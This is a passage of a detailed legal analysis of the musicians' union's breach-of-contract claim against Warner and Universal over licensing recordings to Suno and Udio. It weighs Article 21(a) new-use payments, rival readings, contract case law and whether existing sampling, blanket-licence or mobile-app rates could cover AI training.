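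| Consumer products, consumer internet videos and new-media programmes | 3% of licence revenue | SPF (two-thirds) and MPTF (one-third) | Same, with a separate rule since 2023 for blanket licences |
| Film or television, fee of $7,500 or less | 7% of revenue or $165, whichever is greater, plus pension | SPF (two-thirds), MPTF (one-third) and pension fund | Same |
| Mobile applications, except music players | 3% of licence revenue | SPF (two-thirds) and MPTF (one-third) | Same rate |
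| Life-cycle videos, such as weddings, and business presentations, fee of $2,500 or less | 3% of licence revenue | SPF (two-thirds) and MPTF (one-third) | Same rate |
| Foreign commercials | 4% of revenue, between $150 and $3,500, plus pension from 2020 | SPF (two-thirds), MPTF (one-third) and pension fund | Maximum now $4,500 |
| Foreign film and television | 3% of revenue, between $100 and $3,500, plus pension from 2020 | SPF (two-thirds), MPTF (one-third) and pension fund | 4%, between $150 and $4,500 |
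| Foreign consumer products, new media and mobile applications | 3% of revenue, up to $3,500 | SPF (two-thirds) and MPTF (one-third) | Same rate and maximum |

Only the two $198 payments go to identified musicians. The percentage payments don't require anyone to find out who played on the track. Article 21(h) describes pooling money in the SPF as a way to avoid the "administrative burden of identifying the individual musician". Pension contributions from these licences also go to the fund as a whole, not to any particular player's account. A session guitarist whose track appears in a mobile app may eventually benefit through one of the funds, but receives no separate payment for that app.

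The definitions exclude some uses that seem similar to those they cover. For example, the 3 per cent rate for new media covers web series and video podcasts, but not full-length scripted programmes that paid streaming services commission. The 2017 text gives *House of Cards* as an example of an excluded programme. The mobile rate was due to expire on 31 January 2020, except for licences that labels had already granted. It remains in the current packet, so the parties evidently renewed it.

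The low-fee rule for film and television shows how much these categories can change the payment. On a $1,000 licence, 7 per cent would be $70, so the minimum of $165 applies ($110 for the SPF and $55 for the MPTF). On a $7,500 licence, the payment is $525. If the fee is one dollar higher, the full film wage is due, which was about $2,526 for the five players in the earlier example, so a producer negotiating near that limit has a reason to keep the fee at $7,500.

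### A song in a video game

Of the uses the contract prices, only video games can pay a named musician directly, though they don't always. Under the 2017 text, a label that licenses a song to a game for a flat fee of $20,000 owes 3 per cent, or $600. The pension fund receives $400 of that and the MPTF $200, so the musicians who played on the song receive nothing directly.

If the fee is $30,000 or more, each session player gets $198 instead. The 14.17 per cent pension contribution adds $28.06, for a total of about $226 before premiums. (At the SRLA's current pension rate of 14.09 per cent, the total would be 16 cents lower.) Players get more if they lead the session, layer extra parts or play a second instrument. The label pays only once, even if it extends or renews that licence.

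A label can owe less after crossing the $30,000 line than just before it. At $29,999 it owes about $900 to the funds. At $30,000, a record with two session players would cost it about $678, if one of them led the session and counts double, as a leader does on an ordinary recording date. A record with 20 ordinary players would cost more than $4,500. On a literal reading, a record by a band whose members are all royalty artists, with no outside musicians, would generate no $198 payments.

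For larger licences, each player gets a modest fixed wage, however much the licence costs. A player gets $226 whether a game company pays $30,000 or $300,000 for a song. For smaller licences, musicians get a percentage of the label's income through their funds.

### When somebody else uses the recording

Article 21(a) applies if "the Company", meaning the label, uses a recording. But labels rarely make films, games or advertisements themselves. They license recordings to others, and Article 24 sets out who then has to pay.

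The label remains responsible unless the company using the recording signs an assumption agreement or has already signed the AFM agreement for that purpose, as the major film studios have. An assumption agreement is a standard form in which the other company takes over the label's obligations under the SRLA for the recordings it is licensing. The form repeats the hypothetical-session formula almost word for word and describes any purpose outside the SRLA as a "new use". If the other company doesn't pay, the union can seek damages from it or ask a court to stop the use.

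Some of the priced uses have different rules. For video games, consumer products, mobile apps and foreign uses, once the union has notice of the licence, it can seek payment only from the licensee. For low-fee films and television, the label must require payment of the musicians' fee as a condition of the licence and bill the producer for it. If the producer pays the label but not the musicians' fee, the label must cover the unpaid fee only if it tried less hard to collect that fee than its own.

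These provisions help explain why the AFM sued the labels and not the AI companies. Unless Suno or Udio signed an assumption agreement, or an AFM contract for the new use, any duty to pay under Article 21(a) stays with the label that granted the licence. It is not publicly known whether either company took on that duty.

### Two letters from October 2011

One of the side letters in the published SRLA, dated 27 October 2011, limits Article 21 for music videos. When a label puts a video to a new use, only the musicians who made its soundtrack qualify for payment. People who only appeared on camera do not qualify, and no one does if the label uses the pictures without the sound.

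The same letter lets labels show music videos without a new-use payment in the ways they had long shown them for promotion. In it, the parties acknowledge that methods of exhibition have changed and extend the exemption to "analogous uses", "unless and until the parties agree to the contrary." Article 21(a) has no such general exemption for other technologies. This contrast supports the AFM only slightly, because the letter extends an existing exemption for promotional videos and does not address an entirely new kind of product.

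In another letter of the same date, the union gave up its past claims to new-use payments from labels that had licensed recordings for video games, consumer products and new media. It kept the right to pursue some of the companies that had used the recordings. In a second release, in April 2017, the union gave up past claims against labels over all the uses in paragraphs (b) to (g), but again kept its claims against licensees.

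The 2011 release suggests that the union believed Article 21 could require payment for uses such as video games before the two sides had settled the terms. But it does not show that the labels agreed, because a company may ask for a release from a claim it considers worthless, just to make sure nobody brings it later.

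## Does the clause require payment when no AI rate exists?

Warner and Universal say no. Article 21(a) requires a label to pay what another AFM agreement would require, and no AFM agreement deals with AI, so they argue that they owe nothing. The union answers that the clause itself creates the duty to pay and that the other agreement only sets the amount. The wording fits the labels' reading somewhat better, but at this stage the union only has to show that its reading is reasonable.

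### The labels' argument

Both record companies reason in the same way:

1. Generative AI is a purpose that the SRLA does not cover.
2. For a purpose like that, Article 21(a) measures payment by the AFM agreement for the new purpose.
3. No AFM agreement covers AI.
4. So the label owes nothing under Article 21(a).

The union accepts that the SRLA doesn't cover AI and has conceded that no other AFM agreement does, but it disputes what this means for payment. If the clause refers to another agreement only to set the amount, payment is still due even though no amount has been set. If the clause requires such an agreement to exist before any payment is due, nothing is owed.

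In a letter of 7 July, reported by Music Business Worldwide, Universal called Article 21(a) "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision". On this view, the clause converts a musician's wage for playing on a record into the wage for film or commercials, which it cannot do when there is no second wage. Universal's August motion made the same point about a payment "measured by an agreement that does not exist".

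That fairly describes how the clause works for a film, where the players' wage doesn't depend on the licence fee. It also shows a weakness in the union's public case, which is largely a complaint that the labels kept the licence revenue. Even if the union won completely on Article 21(a), the most natural result would be a wage for each player on each recording rather than a share of what Suno and Udio pay.

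Warner Music Group went further in its July letter, writing that Article 21 "merely points to other agreements" and "does not itself confer legal rights." This seems too strong. A guitarist who made a record in 1985 never worked under the commercials agreement, and Article 21(a) is what binds the record label to pay that guitarist a commercials wage when the song is used in an advertisement. Warner can win without the broader claim by arguing only that the guitarist's right depends on there being a commercials agreement.

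Warner also quoted the union's website, which describes the payment for a new use as the wages owed under "the agreement that covers the new medium." This seems to match the labels' reading, but whoever wrote it was probably not thinking about a medium without an agreement.

### Two readings of one sentence

Article 21(a) applies when a label uses a recording "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement". The label then "shall pay" the musicians what they would be due "under the AFM agreement that would then be effective" if they had originally made the recording "for the purpose set forth under that agreement".

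The closing words are the best textual evidence for the labels' position. A purpose can be "set forth under that agreement" only if some AFM agreement describes it. The phrase "the AFM agreement" also seems to imply that such an agreement exists.

The union relies on the opening words. "Shall pay" is mandatory, and it applies to any purpose outside the SRLA. In its July letters to Judge Ramos, as Complete Music Update reported, the AFM said that the clause covers all new uses and "not simply those with a rate already established in another AFM agreement". The parties could easily have limited the duty to purposes for which the union has a contract, and they did not. (They could also have written a default rate for everything else, and they didn't do that either.)

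The word "would" helps the union a little more, because Article 21(a) already involves imagining a session that never took place. A court might therefore ask what AFM terms would apply if a company hired musicians to record material for training a model, which a company could do. But the clause calls only for an imaginary session, and the union also needs the court to imagine a contract. The word "then" also hurts the union's argument, because it limits the applicable agreements to those in force at the time of the new use. A rate that the AFM wins in 2027 would not have been in force when Warner licensed its recordings in November 2025.

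So the union has good textual support for a duty and almost none for an amount.

### What the parties knew in March 2023

The current SRLA took effect on 13 March 2023, according to the American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Letter of Acceptance*, the form a label signs to join. Warner stresses that ChatGPT was then less than four months old and that "music-focused platforms like Suno and Udio did not exist". It concludes that neither the SRLA nor any other AFM agreement provides for payment when a label licenses recordings for AI training.

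This explains convincingly why nobody had set a rate. It's a much weaker reason to think Article 21(a) does not apply, because a clause about purposes outside the contract matters most when something new arises after the parties have signed.

AI music was also already known in March 2023. In 2020 OpenAI had published Jukebox, a model that was trained on 1.2 million songs and could generate singing. In October 2022 the record industry's American trade association told the US Trade Representative that AI services training on its members' music without permission were infringing their rights. Five months later the labels renewed an open-ended clause on new uses without excluding AI training, which their association had already complained about. That helps the union only somewhat, since the union renewed the same clause without securing a price for AI training.

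### 1999, the 1940s and 1954

The AFM's main argument about the clause's purpose is based on a bargain that the union dates to 1999. It told the judge that the clause "opened the door to reusing recordings for purposes not known at the time", and that the labels got this freedom in return for promising to compensate the musicians. The union argued that the labels' reading would "swallow the bargain", because it would let them reuse recordings without paying whenever a technology was new enough.

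Two days after Complete Music Update reported this, the American Federation of Musicians filed an amended complaint in which it dates new-use provisions "in one form or another" to as early as the 1940s. Article 21(a) gives a third date, January 1954, and applies to recordings made under any SRLA since then.

The 1954 date excludes older recordings, such as a track from 1950, from new-use payments. It doesn't show when the parties wrote the clause. The same sentence has a separate cut-off of February 2007 for concert DVDs, so the parties must have revised it long after 1954, and after 1999 too.

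The other two dates both come from the union. Everything it has said would be consistent if some kind of new-use rule existed in the 1940s and the two sides revised it heavily in 1999 to reach the present agreement. Complete Music Update's statement that the clause was "added" in 1999 would then be slightly imprecise.

The difference matters because the argument about unknown technologies depends on what the labels gained in 1999. If earlier contracts already let them reuse recordings in any medium for a fee, the deal that the union describes looks less like an exchange. The text of those contracts and the negotiators' notes would help answer this, but the judge won't ordinarily consider such evidence on a motion to dismiss. The amended complaint doesn't mention 1999. The union makes its best historical point only in its letters, and a party can't add facts to its complaint through a letter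 or brief.

### Trying both readings on hearing aids

Suppose a label charges $100,000 to license a 1975 recording, with five session players on it, to a company that uses it to calibrate hearing aids in a factory. The recording never becomes part of the product, so assume none of the SRLA's set prices applies. No AFM agreement covers this use.

On the labels' reading, the five players get nothing. If a film producer had paid the same $100,000 for the same song, they would have received about $2,526 between them. The difference arises because film studios have a contract with the union and hearing-aid manufacturers do not; the players' work and the label's income are the same in both cases. The players also can't refuse the licence, and the label has little reason to agree on a rate quickly, since it pays nothing until there is one.

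On the union's reading, the label owes the musicians a payment, but the SRLA provides no way to calculate it. A judge would have to apply the rate for a similar use or estimate what the union would have charged. The duty would also cover very small uses, such as a university licensing the recording for a single listening experiment. The label could not know what it owed when it signed the licence. For a blanket licence covering thousands of recordings, that uncertainty could amount to millions of dollars.

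Experienced negotiators rarely agree to a debt that nobody can calculate, which favours the labels. But it is hard to believe that a union that had insisted on new-use payments for decades meant to let the most novel uses go unpaid. Perhaps neither side thought about a medium without an agreement. If so, a court can't discover what they intended and has to decide how to deal with the gap in the contract.

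### The conference of 21 July

At the pre-motion conference, the union's lawyer, Eyad Asad, told Judge Ramos that the SRLA contains no rate for AI and that no other union agreement deals with AI either. "We conceded that," he added, according to a transcript that Music Business Worldwide reviewed.

The concession was probably unavoidable, because nobody has produced such an agreement. But it rules out the simplest route to payment, so the AFM now has to persuade the judge either that a duty to pay can exist without a rate or that a rate written for another purpose applies.

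The judge then turned to the labels, said they were presumably benefiting from the AI licences, and asked, "why shouldn't you pay the authors of that music?" The AFM quoted the passage in its September brief. The question is more about fairness than about the text, and the word "authors" favours the union more than the contract does, because Article 26 of the SRLA makes the label the author of the recording. The judge's lead-in may be more useful to the AFM. As Music Business Worldwide quotes it, he said that the companies presumably "are using that music", and Article 21(a) applies only when the label uses a recording. But he prefaced the remark with "based on what Mr. Asad has said", so he was repeating the union's account, not making a finding.

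He also challenged the union's side by comparing AI to sampling in rap, a new use that unions, artists and labels eventually settled by negotiation, and asked, "why is this any different?" The comparison helps the labels because it implies that bargaining is the normal way to price a new use. But it leaves open what a label owed in the years before the parties agreed on a price, and the musicians have no agreed price for AI now.

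In an exchange with Orin Snyder, Universal's lead counsel, Judge Ramos summarised the company's position as he understood it. Universal was not saying that the musicians "are not entitled to anything", he suggested, but that the agreement required it to "sit down with AFM or the artists" and work out how far they would benefit. "Exactly," Snyder replied. "That's precisely correct."

This is softer than the position in Universal's papers, which is that no payment is due without a rate. Article 21(a) gives it little support, because the article contains no instruction to negotiate. Federal labour law separately requires employers to bargain with a union over pay and conditions, and Snyder may have had that in mind. The union would have a weak argument that Universal has now formally admitted that the musicians are entitled to some benefit, because the argument would rest on one word of assent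 to a judge's paraphrase. A contract that only required the two sides to negotiate would also not give the musicians the damages they want.

Warner's counsel said that he had represented the employers since 2009, and that the SRLA's terms on video games and foreign licences came out of a "dissimilar dispute" over whether an applicable AFM agreement already existed. The parties resolved that dispute in bargaining. The AFM quotes this to show that both sides have treated how far existing union terms reach as debatable. The remark arguably helps the labels more, because people argue about whether an applicable agreement exists when they think payment depends on the answer.

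### How courts read a labour contract

Federal law governs Section 301 cases, and for most purposes it applies the ordinary rules of contract. The leading modern decision is *M&G Polymers USA v. Tackett* (2015). Retired workers sued after their former employer told them to start contributing to the cost of their health insurance. The appeals court had presumed that a union and an employer who agree on retiree health benefits normally mean them to last for life. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that presumption as "a thumb on the scale" for the retirees. It told judges to read collective contracts like other contracts, at least where the ordinary rules are consistent with federal labour policy.

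*Tackett* makes the AFM's case harder because Judge Ramos can't assume that a musicians' contract was meant to pay musicians for AI. The Supreme Court also refused to read a promise of lifetime benefits into a contract that didn't say how long benefits would last, and the labels can argue that the SRLA is just as silent about AI. The parallel isn't exact, because Article 21(a) does promise payment for purposes that the contract leaves out.

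*Tackett* also bears on the union's claim that the labels' reading would nullify the bargain. Courts try to avoid interpretations that make a promise illusory, meaning that it binds nobody. The appeals court had worried that the employer's reading would make the promise illusory for many retirees, but the Supreme Court replied that a partly illusory promise is not illusory. Even on the labels' reading, Article 21(a) still requires payment to musicians for films and domestic commercials, so the union can't say that the clause would be worthless. It can reasonably argue that the clause would fail in the situation it was written for, but that argument about purpose is weaker.

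The decision is more favorable to the AFM if the contract is ambiguous. In a concurring opinion for four justices, Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a court may then look at outside evidence of what the parties intended. In this case, that would include the bargaining history from 1999 and whatever the two sides said to each other in 2023.

A contract is ambiguous if it still has more than one reasonable meaning after a court applies the usual rules of interpretation. Disagreement between the parties does not by itself make a contract ambiguous. In *CNH Industrial v. Reese* (2018), the Supreme Court reversed an appeals court that had found a contract ambiguous by relying on presumptions the Court had rejected in *Tackett*.

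If the contract is ambiguous, the plaintiff usually survives a motion to dismiss. The federal appeals court whose decisions bind Judge Ramos applied this rule in *Eternity Global Master Fund v. Morgan Guaranty Trust* (2004), a dispute over contracts that insured an investor against a default on Argentine bonds. Argentina had offered its creditors a voluntary exchange of old debt for new, and the contracts did not make clear whether that counted as a restructuring. The trial judge dismissed the contract claim, but the appeals court revived it because the terms could reasonably be read either way.

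The AFM is asking for the same treatment. Its September brief describes Article 21(a) as "reasonably susceptible to more than one interpretation" and argues that a plausible reading is all it needs. Judge Ramos therefore has three ways to go on the payment claim:

- He can find that the clause clearly requires an existing AFM agreement, and dismiss the claim.
- He can find that it clearly requires payment for every new use, which would leave little to argue about except the amount.
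- He can find it ambiguous, deny the motions and let both sides gather evidence of what they meant.

An ambiguous clause can let a claim survive a motion to dismiss, but it doesn't prove the claim. In a commercial dispute between the memory-chip companies Netlist and Samsung, the Ninth Circuit (2023), the appeals court for the western states, held that a supply clause was ambiguous because it was unclear whether Samsung's obligation was limited to a joint project that had failed. The court overturned the judgment Netlist had won on that point. The AFM would face the same risk if, after obtaining discovery, it asked the judge to rule in its favor without a trial.

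The union seems more likely to survive the motion to dismiss than to ultimately win on Article 21(a). The words "shall pay" support its claim, and the clause doesn't address purposes for which there is no AFM agreement. Dismissal is still quite possible, because a judge could reasonably decide that the phrase "set forth under that agreement" resolves the question in Warner's favor.

### When a court can supply a price

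A contract can be enforceable even if it doesn't set a price. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a court can supply a reasonable term when the parties have made a binding bargain but left out an essential term. For example, a homeowner who asks a plumber to fix a leak without discussing the fee still owes a reasonable fee.

The closest match to Article 21(a) is in the Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted for sales of goods. If a buyer and seller tie their price to an outside standard, such as a published market rate, and nobody publishes the rate, the code sets a reasonable price, provided that the parties meant to be bound anyway. If they meant to be bound only once the standard had produced a price, there is no contract. The code doesn't apply to the SRLA, which isn't a sale of goods, but by analogy the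 AFM would have to prove that the labels meant to owe money for a new use even if the outside standard turned out not to exist.

New York's highest court made a similar distinction in two cases. In *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher* (1981), a shop's lease could be renewed at a rent "to be agreed upon". The tenant had been paying $650 a month, the landlord demanded $900, and the court refused to choose a figure because the lease contained no method for setting one. In *Cobble Hill Nursing Home v. Henry & Warren Corp.* (1989), the court enforced an option to buy a nursing home because the contract, though it stated no price, provided that the state health department would determine one.

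Article 21(a) falls between the two. Like the nursing-home option, it has a method for finding the price. That method works for films, but for AI it relies on an agreement that doesn't exist. The labels would say this puts the musicians in the same position as the delicatessen's tenant. The AFM's best response is that the lease contained no promise about the amount, whereas the SRLA at least identifies a principle, which is to pay the players as though the label had hired them for the new purpose.

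Warner relies on *Candid Productions v. International Skating Union* (1982), from the same federal court in Manhattan. A television producer claimed that the skating union had broken a promise to negotiate in good faith over broadcasting rights. The judge held the promise too vague to enforce, writing that a court's powers do not include "the right to make an agreement for the parties." Judges in that court have since enforced some promises to negotiate, so the case is less decisive now. It would still be a problem for the union if Judge Ramos adopted Universal's position as he summarized it. If the SRLA only obliges the labels to discuss AI, *Candid* suggests that a court may not be able to set the payment itself.

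All these rules allow a judge to fill in a number when the parties have already agreed that somebody owes one. They do not allow the judge to create the obligation. The AFM seems to recognise this. It told the court in September that it wasn't asking for terms "the parties did not agree to", only for enforcement of the payment and notice rules in the SRLA. (The labels have a separate objection, that in a labour dispute a court that picks a rate intrudes on collective bargaining.)

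### The settlement money

The AFM also objects that musicians got none of the money the labels received for past copying. In the amended complaint, it accuses the labels of keeping the "settlement proceeds", though the formal request for damages doesn't mention them.

Warner wrote in a footnote that no provision of the SRLA or any other AFM agreement entitles members to part of a litigation settlement. That looks right on the contract's wording, since Suno's unauthorised copying is hard to describe as a use by Warner. Even if that copying counted as a new use, the size of the settlement would not affect what a player earned.

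To get round this, the AFM alleges that the labels licensed their catalogues "on both a retroactive and prospective basis". If a label went back and authorised the earlier copying, the union can argue that the label turned it into a licensed use. Whether that works depends on what the settlements provide. In *Davis v. Blige* (2007), a case about songs on a Mary J. Blige album, the federal appeals court in New York distinguished a settlement, in which the owner gives up the right to sue over an unauthorised use, from a retroactive licence, which is meant to make the use lawful after the fact. The court was protecting a copyright co-owner who had not agreed to the licence, and session players aren't co-owners. The distinction is still relevant because a backdated licence would give the union an argument under Article 21(a), while a promise not to sue over past copying would give it very little.

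Money that a label calls a settlement may also pay for future use. Warner ended its lawsuit and licensed its recordings to Suno in the same deal. If Suno paid a single sum, the two companies would have decided without the musicians how much of it was for past use. A court might not accept their division, but it would need to see the agreements before questioning it.

### The labels' warnings of 2024

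The union's brief emphasizes that the record companies, when they were suing Suno and Udio in 2024, told the courts that the AI companies were "replacing the work of human artists" and might end up "overrunning the market for human-made sound recordings." The AFM calls the record companies' present position "especially untenable" given those statements. It compares the statements with the 2025 announcements, in which Universal spoke of doing right by "our artists and songwriters" and Warner's chief executive called the Suno deal a victory that "benefits everyone." Houghton describes this part of the brief as a claim of hypocrisy.

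The labels' warning that unlicensed AI would harm artists is weak evidence of what the contract requires. It is consistent with their current argument that one clause in a labour agreement does not entitle session players to a payment. The labels also did not promise in 2024 to share any future licence fees with session musicians.

American courts sometimes use a doctrine called judicial estoppel to stop a party from contradicting what it told another court. They generally ask whether the two positions clearly conflict and whether the earlier court accepted the first one. Universal and Warner settled with Udio, and Warner with Suno, before any judge had ruled on the harm to artists. In any case, the AFM has pleaded only breach of contract.

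The facts about harm have also become less clear. The amended complaint cites the streaming service Deezer, which reported in April 2026 that it was receiving almost 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, about 44 per cent of its daily uploads. But few people may ever play those tracks. According to the National Law Review, the Universal executive Michael Nash told investors in March 2026 that AI tracks made up less than 0.5 per cent of genuine listening and would not hurt the company's revenue. The union could use his remarks to embarrass Universal, which had warned the courts of a flood of AI tracks. But if he is right, they also weaken the union's claim that musicians are losing their audience to machines.

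The warnings do support the AFM on one smaller point, its claim that licensing recordings to build an AI generator is a new use. The labels described generators as competing with records, not as another way to deliver records to listeners. They have not seriously contested that claim, since their own defence assumes that the SRLA does not cover AI.

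## Could a rate already in the contract apply to AI?

No existing rate fits AI training well, though one or two might fit particular features of the services. The AFM has pointed to the SRLA's fees for sampling and to the streaming and film rates that might apply once somebody releases an AI-generated track. Three other provisions look at least as relevant on paper: a 2023 rule on blanket licences, the rate for mobile applications, and Article 20's rule on using one record in another. Neither side appears to have relied on those three in court.

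The union has good reason to look for an existing rate that covers even part of what Suno and Udio do. Finding one would weaken the labels' defence, which is that there is no AFM agreement for Article 21(a) to refer to.

### What counts as a sample

Sampling means taking part of an existing recording, such as a drum break, and using it in a new song. Unlike a synthesizer, which imitates a musician, a sample, Abramson wrote in the *New York University Law Review*, "is a recording of a musician playing an instrument."

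The SRLA's sampling terms are in Exhibit A, the schedule of wages, not in Article 21. In that exhibit, the American Federation of Musicians and the labels defined a sample as "the encoding of a portion of a phonograph record" into a sampler, computer, hard drive or other device, for later playback "for use in another song".

A label that licenses a sample for a commercially released record pays $400 to the SPF, the session players' common fund. It pays another $250 for each further sample from the same recording, however often the new song repeats that sample. If the label earns more than $25,000 from the licence, it owes 2 per cent of that revenue instead, so a $100,000 licence costs it $2,000. The SPF deducts its expenses and divides the rest equally among the session players it can identify on the sample. Five players sharing that $2,000 would get a little under $400 each. Royalty artists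 and symphonic musicians get nothing under these terms.

The definition of a sample excludes material that is all or substantially all of a recording. Once a label has paid the sampling fee, it owes the players no further payment for that sample, not even a new-use payment.

### Is training a form of sampling?

In its September brief, the AFM argued that these terms provide a rate for part of what the labels licensed. It said that even under the labels' reading of the contract, the sampling provisions offer "an existing contractual payment reference" and at the very least make dismissal premature, according to Music Business Worldwide.

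The argument works for the first half of the definition, because an AI company encodes recordings into a computer before it trains a model on them. But it copies whole recordings, which are excluded. The union could reply that training software often processes a song in short segments, each of which is a portion. The bigger difficulty is that AI companies don't encode the recordings to play them back in another song.

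On 20 October 2026, Suno answered a second suit by the labels, over 60,202 more recordings. It admitted building its models by showing the program millions of recordings and deriving statistics from them, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Udio (2024), in its answer to the labels' copyright suit, denied that its model was a library "outputting a collage of 'samples'" and wrote that it stores no copies of any recording.

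Both companies were defending themselves against infringement claims, so they had a strong incentive to describe the process this way. But Universal Music Group (2024), which was suing them at the time, gave a compatible account in a December letter to the US Copyright Office, writing that the AI service digitally generates the sound file.

The fees don't suit training either, because they are designed for a label licensing an identifiable piece of one recording for one new song. Udio reportedly produced 864,000 files a day in 2024. If each were a commercial release containing a single sample, the fees would total about $346 million a day.

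### Is a remix mode closer?

The closest match is Remix, the mode of Udio's planned Starstruck app that reworks an existing recording. If the app keeps the original drum track and generates new guitars and keyboards around it, that looks very much like sampling, because part of a recording has gone into a computer and come out in a different piece of music. If the app uses the original only as a guide and generates every sound afresh, no musician's playing carries over. Public descriptions of the app don't make clear which it does.

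The other modes help the union less. Reimagine replaces the music, so it removes the session players' work. Cover and Create are mainly about a featured artist's style or voice.

Even a remix that keeps the original drums may not qualify. A new version of a song is arguably not "another song", and if most of the original remains, the exclusion for near-whole recordings applies. The fee also depends on a commercially released record, and falls due within 30 days of that release. A fan's creation that never leaves the app may not count as a release at all, and if Starstruck has not opened, there is nothing yet to pay for. (The SRLA does exclude some remixes from the definition of a sample, but those are later versions of a song that already contains one. That exclusion wouldn't catch Starstruck.)

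So the sampling terms give the AFM a plausible rate for one mode of one planned app, if the app reuses the original sound. Whether it does is a question of fact that the union can't answer while discovery is on hold.

### When an output reaches Spotify or a film

In its July letters to Judge Ramos, the AFM argued instead that AI-generated music may later be streamed or accompany videos, and that existing agreements cover those uses. Complete Music Update summarised this as a fallback argument that, if Article 21(a) has to refer to an agreement, it could refer to the ones for streaming or synchronisation (setting music to pictures).

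In its amended complaint, the American Federation of Musicians alleges that Udio's users can market their tracks on Spotify. The union took this allegation from the labels' own copyright complaint against Udio, which predates the settlements. Udio has since blocked downloads, but Suno still allows them for paying users. In practice, the argument is therefore stronger against Warner than against Universal, which has no deal with Suno.

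But the film rate may not apply just because it exists. Suppose a Suno user generates a jazz track and a film producer licenses it. The model was trained on millions of recordings, including a bassist's 1985 session. Under the film agreement, musicians get paid when a film uses a record they played on, but this film contains no sound that the bassist made. The licence fee would go to the user or to Suno, and Warner wouldn't be using or licensing anything at that point.

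Copyright law draws a similar line for recordings. In an August 2025 motion to dismiss another copyright suit, Suno cited section 114(b) of the Copyright Act to argue that a new recording infringes an older one only if it "borrows the actual sounds of the original". On that view, an imitation does not infringe the copyright in the recording, however close it is.

The SRLA can be more generous to musicians than copyright law. It provides new-use payments even to musicians whose parts an advertiser removes, so the union can argue that a musician needn't be audible in the final product. But the advertiser is still using a piece of the record. A typical AI output contains no such piece, so the union would do better to argue that training the AI is itself the use.

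Some outputs may come much closer to a recording. In 2026, a judge let federal copyright claims against Suno proceed where the plaintiffs alleged that some outputs were near-verbatim copies, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026). The judge was assessing allegations and made no finding about how often such copies occur. The AFM's complaint lists outputs that resemble "Billie Jean", "I Get Around" and other hits, but it took those examples from the labels' suits. A track can also resemble a song without containing anyone's performance of it.

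SAG-AFTRA, the union for screen actors and vocalists, reached its own recording contract with Warner, Universal, Sony and Disney in 2024. It won payments for streaming AI-generated tracks that include synthetic vocals, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Contract with Groundbreaking A.I. Protections and 26.3% Compounded Wage Increase Approved* (2024). This is also some evidence that the ordinary streaming terms did not already cover such tracks, since the singers would have had less need to bargain for these payments if they had. The AFM has no equivalent term for synthetic guitars or drums.

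The outputs argument looks even stranger given the SRLA's definition of a musician, which includes people who make computers play music. Read literally, that definition covers the person who typed the prompt for an AI-generated track.

### The 2023 rate for blanket licences

When the AFM and the labels amended the SRLA in 2023, they added a rate for blanket licences covering "any non-traditional use". A label pays 0.36 per cent of its worldwide receipts from the licence, capped at 0.55 per cent of its US receipts. The amendment also waives new-use claims.

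The clause seems at first to fit the Suno and Udio deals, which the AFM describes as covering a substantial part of each label's catalogue. But the union didn't plead it in its amended complaint. Warner Music Group didn't cite it in July either, when it listed video games, internet synchronisation and mobile applications as uses with rates in the SRLA and called the contract "silent as to AI licensing." Music Business Worldwide's account of the union's September brief doesn't mention the clause. The analysis below is a reading of the text, not an argument that either side is known to have made in court.

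Take an invented licence that earns a label $10 million, of which $6 million comes from the United States:

1. The basic payment is 0.36 per cent of $10 million, or $36,000.
2. The maximum is 0.55 per cent of $6 million, or $33,000.
3. The label pays the lower figure, $33,000.

The cap takes effect whenever less than about 65 per cent of the receipts come from the United States. At the ordinary non-traditional rate of 3 per cent, the same $10 million would produce $300,000, about nine times as much. (The ordinary rate is for licences in the United States or Canada. If only the US receipts counted, it would produce $180,000.)

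Whether the clause covers AI depends on what "non-traditional" means. Article 21(c) defines a "Non-Traditional Use" as only the uses that carry its 3 per cent rate: consumer products, consumer internet videos such as photo slide shows, and new-media programmes. Training a model on a company's servers is none of these. If the 2023 clause uses the same definition, it doesn't apply to AI training, however much of the catalogue the licence includes.

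The word "any" supports the opposite reading. So does Article 21(g), on foreign licences, where the parties wrote "non-traditional use" without capitals to refer to mobile applications as well as the uses in Article 21(c). They evidently didn't always confine the phrase to its formal definition. But even there they applied it only to uses named in the contract, and AI is not one of them.

The clause may have been meant for services like TikTok. The singers' contract has a nearly identical provision, with the same two percentages, for licences that let a company use all or much of a catalogue "at the licensee's discretion", according to SAG-AFTRA's *2021-2026 Sound Recordings Code MOA*. The union told its members that TikTok takes blanket licences from the labels, and that the labels had agreed to pay for those uses as streaming. TikTok users add songs to their own short videos, which is similar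 to the photo slide shows in Article 21(c). This explanation makes a narrow reading more likely, but it isn't conclusive because it comes from another union, a year after the AFM's amendment.

If the clause covered AI, the AFM could show that a rate already existed and that the labels had failed to pay it. But the union would give up a claim of unknown size in exchange for about a third of one per cent of the licence revenue, and the labels could cite the waiver against any larger demand under Article 21(a).

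The clause would give the labels a very low price, but to claim it they would have to abandon their position that the SRLA has no price for AI and admit that they owed money and hadn't paid. Each side probably has its own reasons to leave the clause alone for now. It could matter more if Judge Ramos ever has to choose a reasonable amount, because it records what the parties thought musicians should get from one kind of catalogue-wide licence.

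### Mobile applications and Article 20

The 3 per cent rate in Article 21(e) applies when a label licenses a record "for use in a Mobile Application". Starstruck is reportedly a phone app for making new tracks, so the exception for music players probably doesn't cover it.

The wording fits a remix mode better than training. When a fan selects a recording and alters it on a phone, the app is using that recording. It is harder to say the app is using a recording when a model was trained on it months earlier on a server, even if people reach the model through the app. If the service also runs in a web browser, as Suno's does, it is also unclear how much of the licence revenue belongs to the phone version.

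Under the rule for mobile licences, once the union has notice of the deal, it may collect only from the licensee, here Udio. The labels have given no such notice, according to the AFM, so they couldn't easily use that rule to escape the claim.

Article 20 covers the use of a record "in another phonograph record". An AI output is a digital audio file, which meets the SRLA's definition of a record. If a remix contained part of the original and changed it substantially, Article 20 might require the label to pay every session player as though for a new recording. If the app only remixed the original, the label would owe nothing. But the article requires the old record to be in the new one, so the objection to the sampling terms also applies here when a model generates all the sound itself.

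The table applies each provision to the invented $10 million licence, assuming that it covers 10,000 recordings with five ordinary session players on each.

| Provision | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 blanket rate | 0.36% of worldwide receipts, capped at 0.55% of US receipts | $33,000 |
| Sampling, treating the deal as one licence | 2% of revenue | $200,000 |
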